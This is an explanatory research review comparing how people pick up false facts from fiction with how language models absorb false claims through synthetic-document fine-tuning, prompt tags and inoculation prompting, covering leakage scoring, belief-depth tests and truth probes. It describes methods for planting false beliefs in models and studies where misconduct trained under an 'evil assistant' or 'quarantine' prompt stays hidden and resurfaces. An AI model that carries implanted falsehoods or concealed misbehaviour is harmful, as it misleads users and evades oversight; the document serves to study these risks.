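Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, ran something close to the first control. They wanted a single model that would accept any fact in a special tag in its system prompt, to avoid training a new model for every false belief. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B, on documents about roughly a thousand false facts. Before each document, the system prompt stated the relevant claim inside a tag that labeled it as a fact. Nothing in the prompt marked the claim as false or asked the model to pretend.

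The researchers trained the model at three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. At the lowest rate, the model accepted the false facts when the tag was present, but without the tag it did so no more often than an untrained model. At the two higher rates, it also asserted them without the tag. So a tag in the system prompt can limit a model's acceptance of a false claim to prompts with that tag, even without role-play, at least when the learning rate is low.

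The frame failed when Sutradhar and Roger trained models only on documents. With no tag in the prompt, these models asserted false facts 56% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 67% and 77% at the two higher ones, compared with 10% for the reference model. To prevent this, they mixed in ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, and paired them with the original model's answers. These examples showed the model how to respond when the frame was absent.

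In Slocum and colleagues' training data, the model saw thousands of texts in which a warning preceded the false claim and hardly any in which the true claim appeared without a warning. Half of the training text was ordinary web pages, but few of those would have given the right temperature for baking a cake. This imbalance may partly explain why the warnings didn't work. If so, adding correct documents without warnings on the same subjects should help, though researchers would then need to check how much of the improvement came from the warnings and how much from the model relearning the truth.

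Research on behavior offers evidence about the third control. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of bad conduct under a system prompt that asks for it, then remove the prompt before using the model. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful advice under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then asked it unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers, meaning broadly harmful or hostile ones, was 1.2% with no system prompt and 48.1% with the original prompt restored.

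The prompt had hidden the model's bad conduct without removing it. If factual claims work the same way, a model could pass a test for leakage and still have the claim in its weights. A proper test would need to run an untrained model on the same prompts, as Kwon and colleagues did, because an instruction to be evil can make any model behave worse.

They also found that prompts quite different from the original could bring back the bad conduct. Similarity between the model's internal state under a prompt and its state during training best predicted which prompts would do so. Across prompts, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of bad conduct, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' meaning. In earlier experiments, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that even the innocent prompt "You write secure code" could revive bad conduct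 in models trained on insecure code. They caution that knowledge may also leak into the model despite the inoculation.

If a model learned false claims under an instruction to pretend, it might assert them when a question happens to put it in a similar state. For instance, a user might ask for a recipe in a playful tone, and the model might recommend baking the cake at 450°F.

A label can also fail because the model has never learned what it means. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" token and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining it, in which AI systems behaved badly in quarantine and properly outside it. The researchers then trained the model to give risky advice when the system prompt placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

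With the system prompt, a model that had read documents explaining the token gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompt but had not read them. On tests of other kinds of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%. In both cases, the explanation removed a little under 60% of the misconduct, while the system prompt alone did not help. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling those from training brought back some of the misconduct even without the token.

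This research is about conduct, and its results may not hold for facts. A model that learns to give dangerous advice has learned something about how to act, and a system prompt is a natural place for instructions about that. The model has less obvious reason to treat the boiling point of water as depending on the system prompt. Still, the quarantine experiment suggests that a label marking claims as false could work better if the model were first trained on documents explaining what the label means for the claims that follow it.

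### Learning which sources to trust

Readers judge a claim by its source as well as by any warning that it is false. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models do the same by rewriting their documents in four ways. The first set replaced the people and institutions with famous, credible ones, the second replaced them with believable invented ones, and the third removed all affiliations. None of these changes affected how readily the models accepted the claims. The fourth set replaced technical language with everyday wording, which somewhat lowered acceptance on some tests. But this change also made the documents more generic, so it's hard to say whether the loss of authority was responsible.

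*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) had earlier found that models can learn to take in more from a source that has proved reliable. In the first of two stages, the model reads short definitions that link a made-up alias to a famous person, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random string that stands for a source. The model also trains on questions about the alias, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

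There are two such source tags, one reliable and one unreliable. When an alias is defined under the reliable tag, the answers always match the person named. Under the unreliable tag they never match, so a definition may say that an alias refers to Socrates while the answers describe someone else. Because the tags are random strings, the model can learn which one is reliable only from which definitions help predict the answers.

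In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions under both tags, but not on any questions. When they then asked it about the new aliases, its answers matched the definitions from the reliable source more often than those from the unreliable one, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the sources differently. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text.

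The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, mostly with a 2.8-billion-weight model. It grew as the tags became more reliable guides to the truth, and it was larger in bigger models, first becoming noticeable at about a billion weights. It disappeared when the person's name did not come last in the definition. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under a completely new tag than with those under the tag that had proved reliable. In the first stage, it also learned some of the unreliable definitions, even though they hindered it on the questions it was training on.

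These findings are compatible with Slocum and colleagues' null result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on two sources with opposite track records, with thousands of opportunities to compare them. Slocum and colleagues' models could have learned at most, from pretraining, that some institutions are generally more credible than others. All the documents in each run supported the same claim, so training never required a model to choose between a professor and a stranger who disagreed. A preference as small as the one in the alias experiment could also easily disappear when tens of thousands of documents repeat the claim.

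*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) provides further evidence that a tag's usefulness matters. Jia and Wu trained models on multiple-choice questions in which a note such as "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained on the same questions without notes chose it 12% to 16% of the time in the main comparison. The wording of the note hardly mattered, since the nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward".

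How often the models followed a note depended heavily on how reliable it had been in training. In one set of science questions, they followed a misplaced note 5.3% of the time if the note had been right in half of the training examples and 94.6% if it had always been right. Once they depended on the note, an instruction to ignore it had almost no effect. A model can therefore give a label great weight when the label helps it get the training answers right. Slocum and colleagues' warnings didn't help in this way because the text below a warning always supported the false claim. Using the warning would not have made a model better at predicting the next word.

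Despite this result, models don't necessarily treat every label as an arbitrary signal. When Jia and Wu put the words "Correct answer" beside one option and a reward note beside another, a Llama model trained on reward notes chose the option marked correct 96.9% of the time. It could use at least some of the words' meaning when they appeared in the question. A label marking a training document as false is harder for a model to use because the label is no longer present when someone asks a question.

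Keeping labels in the training text may help modestly. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text from different places, found that keeping source information during pretraining gave models a small but consistent advantage over adding it only when asking a question. The web address was probably the most useful part, since it can identify both the country and the news outlet. The study proposes testing other source information in the same way, including whether a text came from a book or the web. A tag separating novels from reference works would be a natural extension, and it would be more like the label on a work of fiction than Slocum and colleagues' warnings are.

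### When the claim is in the prompt

Leakage should be less likely when a false claim is in the prompt, because the frame is still in the model's context. Before training, Sutradhar and Roger's model accepted false facts in the tag 30% of the time, but asserted them without naming the prompt as the source only 8% of the time. After training on documents about 40 other false facts, with 500 documents for each, these figures rose to 57% and 32%. The training made the model more likely to accept a false claim and, when it did, less likely to name the source.

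Sutradhar and Roger also note that models acted on false facts more often when the facts were written in a narrative style. This is a reason for caution about novels and stories, although a model may have no reason to think that a claim in a narrative style is fictional.

Models may not give the right weight to information about a source's reliability, even when it is in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested one Gemma model and one Qwen model on multiple-choice questions after telling them which option a predictor had chosen, varying only the predictor's stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and one that is right 0% of the time gives a good reason to reject its choice. Both models nevertheless moved substantially toward the predictor's choice in each case. They also moved further toward a predictor with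 a stated accuracy of 1% than toward one with 5%. Seeing an answer seems to have made the models more likely to choose it, even when the prompt gave them good reason to reject it.

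## Do the tests given to people and to models measure the same thing?

The tests measure only partly the same thing. The quiz that readers take and the open questions that models answer both test how often a reader or model gives a false claim as a fact, but researchers score them differently. Scoring the first narrator experiment the way Slocum and colleagues score models raises net leakage from 32 points to 50, using the same answers. Researchers can also read a model's internal activity, and psychologists can ask readers whether they knew a fact before the story, but neither test has a close equivalent for the other group.

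### Scoring the same answers in two ways

The lure rates from the narrator experiments are shares of all questions on the relevant facts, including those left blank. In the first experiment, students left 42% of the questions about story facts blank. Another 8% or 9% must have received wrong answers that didn't match the lure.

To score the students as Slocum and colleagues score models, we drop the blanks and the other errors:

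Model-style score = lure answers ÷ (lure answers + correct answers)

This gives 36.5 ÷ (36.5 + 21.2), or 63%, for the misleading version and 4.6 ÷ (4.6 + 30.6), or 13%, for the neutral version.

| Experiment and version | Lure, share of all questions | Correct, share of all questions | Model-style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator experiment 1, misleading | 36.5% | 21.2% | 63% |
| Narrator experiment 1, neutral | 4.6% | 30.6% | 13% |
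| Narrator experiment 1, accurate | 3.5% | 51.4% | 6% |
| Narrator experiment 2, misleading, expert narrator | 53.4% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Narrator experiment 2, misleading, forgetful narrator | 39.4% | 25.1% | 61% |
| Narrator experiment 2, accurate, both narrators | 2.2% | 52.8% | 4% |

In the second experiment, net leakage rises from 51 to 76 points for the expert narrator and from 37 to 57 for the forgetful one. Differences this large can change the result of a comparison. The model that learned the "ignore below" claim endorsed it in 80% of its clear answers. That is more than twice the students' 36.5% in the first experiment, but only 17 points above their model-style score and equal to the score of the students who read the expert narrator.

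The frame discount is less sensitive to the scoring. Describing the narrator as forgetful rather than expert cut net leakage by 27% under the original scoring and 25% under the model-style scoring, because the model-style scoring inflates leakage by a similar proportion for both descriptions. If this holds in other experiments, it would be safer to compare people and models on how much a frame reduces leakage than on how often they repeat the lure.

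A model-style score can also rise when nobody gives the lure more often, because it combines the false answers a story produces with the correct answers it prevents. Houts used an open quiz because it shows these two effects separately. Suppose a story made students forget some answers, so that correct answers fell from 30.6% to 21.2% while the lure rate stayed at 4.6%. The score would rise from 13% to 18%, which would look like leakage.

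Discarding answers can understate net leakage as well as exaggerate it. For example, it can hide the drop in refusals on the latest news events, from 50% before training to 20% after. In an invented example with those refusal rates, the untrained model favors the lure in 60% of its clear answers and the trained model in 90%, a difference of 30 points. If we count the refusals, the rates become 30% and 72%, and the difference grows to 42 points because the trained model also answers more often.

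Stories may have a similar effect on people. Students in the second narrator experiment left 30% of the questions about story facts blank, compared with 36% of the unrelated questions, although there was no such gap in the first experiment. An instruction not to guess therefore also affects which readers' answers are counted, because readers who are unsure can leave a question blank, while a chat model without that instruction will usually produce an answer.

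The answers also differ in length. A student writes a word or two, which a researcher can check against the lure, while a model may write several paragraphs. If a model's answer recommends 450°F but ordinary butter, the judging model has to decide whether repeating that much of the false account is enough to count. A long answer can also include qualifications that students aren't prompted to give on a quiz, so Sutradhar and Roger separately counted the answers that asserted a false claim without naming the prompt as its source.

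### Changing the form of the question

People accept far more falsehoods on a true-or-false test than they produce on an open quiz. The form of the question seems to matter less for models. Slocum and colleagues got similar scores from open questions and from multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. This may be partly because their judge discards open answers that fit neither account, which leaves only two kinds of answer, as in the multiple-choice questions.

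Rapp and colleagues had students choose between true and false claims shown side by side, as models do in multiple-choice tests, but they used this to find out what students knew without the story. If readers took that test after a misleading story, their results would be easier to compare with a model's multiple-choice score than results from a quiz or a true-or-false test.

A harder test for models has no close match in the research on readers. Slocum and colleagues gave the model full true and false accounts and asked it to reason about which was correct. For the egregious claims, scores were low even when the model had given the false answer to open questions. The equivalent for a reader would be choosing between two equally detailed encyclopedia entries, one with the Pacific as the largest ocean and one with the Atlantic.

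Psychologists also measure how long people take to read and answer. In the third narrator experiment, students took about 2.6 seconds to accept a false statement from the story and between 3.2 and 3.3 seconds to reject one. The experimenters thought that trust in the narrator might speed up the answers, but they found no reliable difference. Students also did not spend longer reading the lines of the story that contained errors.

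A model's response time is a poor measure of its confidence because it depends mostly on the length of the answer and the hardware. The probability the model assigns to each possible answer is more informative. Before planting any claims through training, Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the original model was to choose the false option on multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims in how well the training worked. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were, on a scale from 1 to 10, were less predictive. A model's truth ratings may therefore be a poor substitute for its probabilities, even though they are more like what psychologists collect from people.

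### Many readers and one model

The 36.5% in the first narrator experiment comes from 576 answers, eight from each of 72 students. The average doesn't show how the errors were spread among the students. Every student might have repeated about three of the eight, or a third of the students might have repeated nearly all of them.

The 80% for the "ignore below" claim comes from one trained model that answered many questions on one subject, so it is not the share of models that would accept the claim. The model gave the false account in some answers and the true one in others, depending on the question and on chance in how it chooses its words. Researchers can remove that chance by having the model always pick the most likely word. A model that gives 450°F in 60% of its answers to a question might then give it every time, with no change to its weights.

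A researcher can't get independent answers by asking a person the same question repeatedly, because the first answer can affect the later ones, as seems to have happened when Marsh and colleagues retested readers after a week. A model's answers in separate conversations don't affect each other, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times.

More answers make the estimate for that model more precise, but they don't show whether the training would work as well on another claim or in another run. Slocum and colleagues' error bars show the variation across claims, but most of their categories had only five claims. The analysis of the narrator experiments, by contrast, allowed for differences between students as well as between facts.

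The closest counterpart to a group of readers would be a set of models trained separately on the same claim, with the documents in a different order each time. Even these models would be more alike than the readers, since they would all start from the same weights. Readers start out knowing different things, which is one reason some of them resist an error that others repeat.

### Does repeating a claim show belief?

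A student may write "the Atlantic" because she thinks it is true, because it is the first ocean that comes to mind, or because she assumes the quiz is about the story. Experimenters try to prevent that assumption by hiding the link between the stories and the quiz. In the first narrator experiment, 28 of the 52 quiz questions had nothing to do with the stories.

A model may likewise give a false answer because it is playing a character instead of its usual assistant persona. An untrained model told to pretend gives the false answer to direct questions, but Slocum and colleagues found that it did so less often when they also told it to examine its reasoning.

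They therefore propose to measure how deeply a model believes a claim by testing whether it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does facts learned in the ordinary way. The table pairs their tests with the closest tests for people.

| Test for models | Nearest test for people | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use the claim in a practical task | None in the story experiments | Readers only answer questions |
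| Reason from the claim to a consequence | Questions about inferences from a story | The story supplies all the premises |
| Answer after a notice that some training was false | Warning that a story contains errors | The warning comes before the story |
| Find what is false in a text that repeats the claim | Marking errors in a story | Readers do it while they first meet the claim |
| Defend the claim in a debate | None in the story experiments | A debriefing corrects people but does not argue with them |
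| Truth probe | None | Brain imaging does not test single claims |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper on how to test whether models are lying, argues that checking whether training has planted a belief in a model takes essentially the same methods as checking for any other belief. It also suggests that how much a belief varies with context depends mostly on what the belief is about, rather than on how the model acquired it. So if a model asserts a planted claim in one conversation and denies it in another, that alone doesn't show that the model is only pretending to believe it, because an ordinary belief on the same subject might vary just as much.

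### Using the claim in related tasks

Readers repeat false facts from fiction and also draw conclusions from them. In *Inferring facts from fiction*, Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012) gave people stories containing two separate statements about the real world, which readers could combine to reach a conclusion the story never stated. For example, a story might say that the Atlantic is the largest ocean and, later, that the deepest trench on Earth is in the largest ocean. A reader who combined the two would conclude that the trench is in the Atlantic.

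On a later general knowledge quiz, readers gave answers that they could have reached only by combining two references in the story. They drew and remembered such conclusions whether or not the conclusions were true, and whether the references were next to each other or many sentences apart. It would be hard to explain this as parroting, since the story did not contain the answer. But readers might have drawn the conclusion to follow the plot and recalled it later, without reconsidering what they thought about oceans.

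Slocum and colleagues had the model trained on the cake claim write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The last two tasks don't mention baking temperatures, but hotter ovens would need more precautions and wear out sooner. Unlike the readers, the model had to supply these connecting facts itself.

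The trained models used most of the claims in such tasks, though they did less well with the egregious ones. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law took this into account when estimating how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another had learned that traders unconsciously favor prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, it built the supposed effect into its plan and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. Although all the training documents were in English, the models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

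Scores on direct questions don't measure how far a claim has spread in this way. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same account. The variety of prompts had little effect on answers to direct questions, but models trained on varied documents were much better at applying the claim elsewhere. Two models could therefore have the same net leakage on a quiz but differ greatly in how often the false claim affects their work.

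Passing these tests doesn't prove belief either. A model that was only given the claim in its system prompt also used it in practical tasks and in reasoning about consequences. Slocum and colleagues could distinguish the prompted models from the trained ones only by challenging them.

### Challenging the answer

In one challenge, a notice in the system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted model often dropped the claim. For example, its prompt had led it to answer that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, but after the notice it correctly answered that they rejected it. The trained model still answered that the amendment passed. Across all claims, the notice lowered the trained models' scores only slightly.

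The nearest human result comes from *Learning errors from fiction*, where a warning failed to stop readers from repeating a story's errors, but those readers got the warning before the story. For a closer match, researchers would tell readers after the story that some of it was false, and then give them the quiz.

Slocum and colleagues also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns and point out contradictions. The trained models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Irish readers who were debriefed about fake news, by contrast, believed it less a week later. This doesn't show that the models are more stubborn than people, because the researchers who had made up the stories corrected the readers themselves, whereas the models faced an opponent with no special authority.

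Models give way to evidence that looks authoritative. When a simulated web search returned the full true account, the trained models were much less likely to assert the false claim. But when the search returned the false account, an untrained model was much more likely to assert it, although it had previously given the right answer. The test therefore seems to measure how far models defer to the information they are shown, and may be a poor measure of how firmly they hold a claim.

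Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and prompted it to question what it had learned. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 word fragments, beyond which it began to repeat itself. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. One answer mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still concluded that 450°F was right.

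That answer shows that the correct fact was still available to the model. Something similar must be true of at least some readers in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, who had confidently given the right answer before they repeated the error. Both the model and these readers could therefore give the false answer without having lost the true one.

Whether a model relies on the false claim or the true one can depend on the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Asking models to find the errors in their own answers sharply reduced egregious claims but had less effect on plausible ones. Telling the model that another model had written the text helped in some cases. Looking for errors also helps human readers, but in the experiments with people they did this while reading, when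 they could still reject a claim before remembering it as a fact.

Another test gives the model a reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm, so a pretending model's role would conflict with its training to avoid harm. For the subtle technical claims and the older news events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained one. Students have no similar reason to avoid the story's answer, since they lose nothing by writing "the Atlantic" on a quiz. Psychologists could pay readers for correct answers, which would at least discourage them from giving the story's answer because they thought it was expected.

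### Asking where the answer came from

Psychologists can also ask readers where they learned something. In Marsh and colleagues' experiments, some readers traced facts to the stories but still thought they had known them all along. They did this even with false answers that people rarely gave without reading the story, so most of them must have been wrong about what they knew beforehand.

Houts asked students whether they had known each answer before reading or had learned it from the story. Marsh and colleagues found that a reader may recognize a fact from the story and also feel that it was already familiar, so two separate questions would be better than a choice between the two.

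Remembering where a false fact came from doesn't necessarily keep people from repeating it. In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) found that older children repeated more of the stories' errors than younger children did, even though they were better at remembering where they had heard a fact. Confusion about the source therefore can't explain why they made more mistakes.

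Gander and colleagues argue that memory for sources is not enough to explain how people keep fact and fiction apart, and they add two other mechanisms. People can reason about the content, as when they conclude that a talking dragon must be made up, and a memory can be linked directly to the idea of fiction. A reader has no obvious reason to reject a story's remark about the size of an ocean, and she may never have marked it as invented. She could then remember the story and still take the remark as fact.

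The nearest test for models is much cruder. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on some false information and asked what it was. In an early version of the training, without the tag or the ordinary web pages, some models could name the planted subject, but they named it about as often when the researchers said the information was true. The training had apparently made them more likely to mention the subject without enabling them to identify the claim as false. With the tag and the web pages, the models could hardly ever name the subject from a single question.

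Asking whether the model had any surprising beliefs worked better, because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text. None of these questions is about the source of a particular answer, as the question to readers is. Researchers could ask a model whether it knew about the 450°F oven before its latest training. They could then check its reply by asking the earlier model the baking question, whereas psychologists can only estimate what a reader would have said without the story.

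### Looking inside the model

The third measure of belief depth, the truth probe, has no real counterpart in people. It is a small classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the pattern of activity they produce inside the model. Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on general knowledge questions, then applied them to the planted claims. They counted a claim as successfully planted only if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

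By this standard, training succeeded for most claims other than the egregious ones. Putting the claim in the system prompt also succeeded, even though prompted models often gave up their claims when challenged. A probe classifying a claim as true is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any pattern that would separate planted falsehoods from genuine facts. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 facts that they had not planted. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods but missed all five about the latest events and three of the five about earlier events. This suggests that the model represents the most plausible falsehoods much as it represents facts.

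Where the probe did find a difference, part of the pattern it used was associated with hypothetical scenarios. A model might therefore assert a claim while still representing it a little like a supposition, which would resemble the partly separate memories that Gerrig and Prentice found in readers of fiction. But the probe also relied on how normal a statement seemed, and the documents were full of words expressing surprise, so it may have detected the style of the training text rather than doubt about the claim.

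Brain imaging can't yet settle the question for people. Gander and colleagues discuss two studies in which brain activity differed between fact and fiction. One used sentences about real and fictional people, and the other used short stories labeled as fact or fiction. Both recorded activity while people processed the text, so they don't show how people later remember it. The first may also have picked up a difference between imagining a realistic face and a cartoonish one. Neither tested whether a reader came to treat a particular false claim as true, which is what a truth probe is meant to detect in a model.

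## Is training on documents comparable to reading a story?

Training on documents is only loosely comparable to reading a story. A person reads the story once, puts it away and answers questions a few minutes later, and no procedure for models matches all of these conditions. With in-context reading, the model sees the story once but still has it when it answers. After training on a few documents, the model answers without the text, but it usually retains little from a single document. Synthetic document fine-tuning has a strong effect but needs thousands of documents about the same claim. Training on a few documents is the closest match, though its results depend on technical settings that have no equivalent in a human reader.

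### Answering with the story still in the prompt

In-context reading is the easiest procedure to match to the human experiments. A researcher can give a model the same story that the students read, with the lure in one sentence, followed by the same quiz. The accurate and neutral versions work as they do with people, and the researcher doesn't have to decide how many documents to use. People sometimes use models this way too, for instance when they upload a novel and ask about the places in it.

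However, the model never has to remember anything. To create the same conditions for people, a psychologist would let them consult the story during the quiz.

Models follow a text in the prompt far more often than students repeat a story's errors (36.5%). In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models gave the prompt's answer 94% to 99% of the time, even for facts they had been most certain of. The prompt contained a single source and nothing to make the model recall a competing answer. These high rates are not necessarily alarming, because the model may simply be reporting what the prompt contains, which is often what users want.

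A drop in accuracy also doesn't show how much the lure itself contributed. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that false statements in the prompt cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 79.4% to 22.4%. But accuracy also fell when the added statements were true, and even when they were the model's own earlier answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a study of six models in which an unrelated passage made them disregard a learned answer in over 60% of cases. Part of the drop therefore comes from having any extra text in the prompt, and measuring that part requires a neutral version of the story.

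The rate also depends on how developers have trained the model to use its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger's original model stated false facts from the prompt as its own knowledge in 9% of answers to simple questions. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, it did so in 86%. Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words as it answered. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, these words appeared no more for false facts than for true ones.

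Putting a story in a model's prompt is a fair way to test whether the model can keep the story apart from what it knows about the real world while both are available, but it can't show what the model would retain once the story was gone.

### Training on a few documents

After training, the model has to answer without the text, as a student does. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a single exposure to a text. They used OLMo, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They resumed its pretraining and inserted invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars, either once, or ten times at intervals of 100 training steps.

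Chang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of the invented facts, which measures how likely the model is to complete a sentence with the right words. It jumped after each exposure, then sank as the model trained on other text. They suggest that a model starts to give a fact as its answer only if the fact appears often enough in training for these small gains to build up faster than they fade. A single document therefore changes the model, but a quiz would probably not detect the change. Students learn much faster, repeating about a third of a story's errors after one reading.

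A few exposures can still have visible effects. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. One text called vermilion the color most often associated with joy. After training on it, the model was more likely to give vermilion as the color of sand or polluted water. Three exposures, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough for such effects to follow a clear pattern. This shows how quickly a text can affect unrelated answers, though it isn't leakage in the sense used here, because the text contained no claim about sand.

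The closest parallel to the story experiments is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions or on neutral background text. These roughly correspond to the misleading, accurate and neutral versions of a story. The misleading set had 100 passages, which made up about 4,500 of 256,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or 1.76%.

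The models were then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. After the misleading posts, they asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Net leakage was therefore about 39 points, close to the 32 points in the first narrator experiment.

This similarity is partly luck, since the models made the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers across three training runs, and another three runs could have given a very different figure. The posts also had no fiction label, and 100 passages is far more than one sentence. On the other hand, ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, so the models usually brought up the claim unasked, which students taking a quiz don't have to do.

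The experiment also shows why the neutral condition should include training. In a related test, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements about capital cities, and its score on a broad exam fell by 4.4 points. Training on true statements lowered the score by almost as much, so most of the drop came from the training itself. If they had compared the model only with its untrained version, they would have attributed the whole drop to the false statements.

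The main objection to this approach is that the effect of an exposure varies with the learning rate and with how many other texts share the same update to the weights. Each passage shared an update with about 2,000 other texts in Chang and colleagues' main experiments, but with seven in Sun and colleagues'. When Chang and colleagues reduced the number to about 130, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the model also forgot the passage sooner. Psychologists can't set how strongly a sentence affects a reader, but a researcher could adjust these settings until fiction leaked into a model's answers at exactly the human rate, so a match at one setting would prove little.

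### Training on thousands of documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning has an effect large enough to measure reliably, and developers already use it. It may also be closer to how models normally learn. If a model retains a fact only after training on it many times, then training on thousands of documents could be its ordinary way of acquiring a belief, as one reading can be for a person. On this view, a fair comparison would have people and models each learn in their usual way.

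But a person who learned in this way would find 450°F given as the temperature for baking a cake in every cookbook, newspaper and textbook she opened. We would hardly call her gullible for believing it. The story experiments show how easily people pick up an error from one source when everything else they know contradicts it, whereas synthetic documents outweigh the other evidence.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to test how many it takes before a model gives the false answer. The false answer typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, models usually gave the false answer for the subtle technical claims and the older news events. For the egregious claims, models continued to give the false answer more often as the number of documents grew.

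The dose of training documents can therefore decide whether models or students seem to resist fiction better. A model trained on 500 documents would typically give the lure little more often than before training, so we might conclude that models resist better, but we would conclude the opposite if we trained the same model on 40,000 documents making the same claim. A headline rate applies to only one dose, and the human experiments use doses so small that a model would learn almost nothing from them.

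The variety of the documents also seems to matter, especially when a claim is less plausible. Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked as well for the more plausible claims, but with 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, the score for the "ignore below" claim fell from 80% to 50%.

Other experiments have changed models' answers with much less training data. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder, using 24 varied examples of each fact. Tian and Rizoiu used up to 1,000 short statements per country in the capital-cities experiment.

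| Experiment | Exposures per claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator experiment 1 (people) | 1 sentence | Net leakage of 32 points |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 or 10 passages | Log-probability rises, then fades |
| Sun and colleagues | 3 presentations of one text | A word from the text spreads to unrelated answers |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 24 varied examples | Model can state the fact and reason from it |
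| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfires | 100 passages | Net leakage of about 39 points |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 500 statements | Two small models prefer the false capital in 18 of 33 cases each |
| Tian and Rizoiu, capitals | 1,000 statements | Eight models prefer the false capital in 96% to 100% of tests |
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents | False answer typically emerges |

The documents Slocum and colleagues typically needed contained at least 200 times as many tokens as the misleading bushfire posts. The experiments used different models, learning rates, claims and tests, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. The amount of text it takes for a model to start repeating a false claim clearly varies.

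Even a rate near 100% may not mean that a model has fully adopted the claim. Tian and Rizoiu had the models play a guessing game in which a fixed rule used their yes-or-no answers to pick a city as a country's capital. After training on 1,000 statements, the models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly. But in the game, their answers led to the false capital only 2 to 14 percentage points more often than those of models trained on true statements.

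### A passing remark or the main subject

The ocean story would work just as well without the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, whereas a synthetic document about cakes is written to persuade the model that they bake at 450°F. To test what makes such documents persuasive, Slocum and colleagues started with ones that were vague, inconsistent and full of placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Stating the false claim more directly and making the details consistent helped a lot, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

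Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, give further reason to doubt that a passing remark would have the same effect. They trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events from 2024, which were too recent to be in the model's earlier training data. After 40 passes through the articles, it answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

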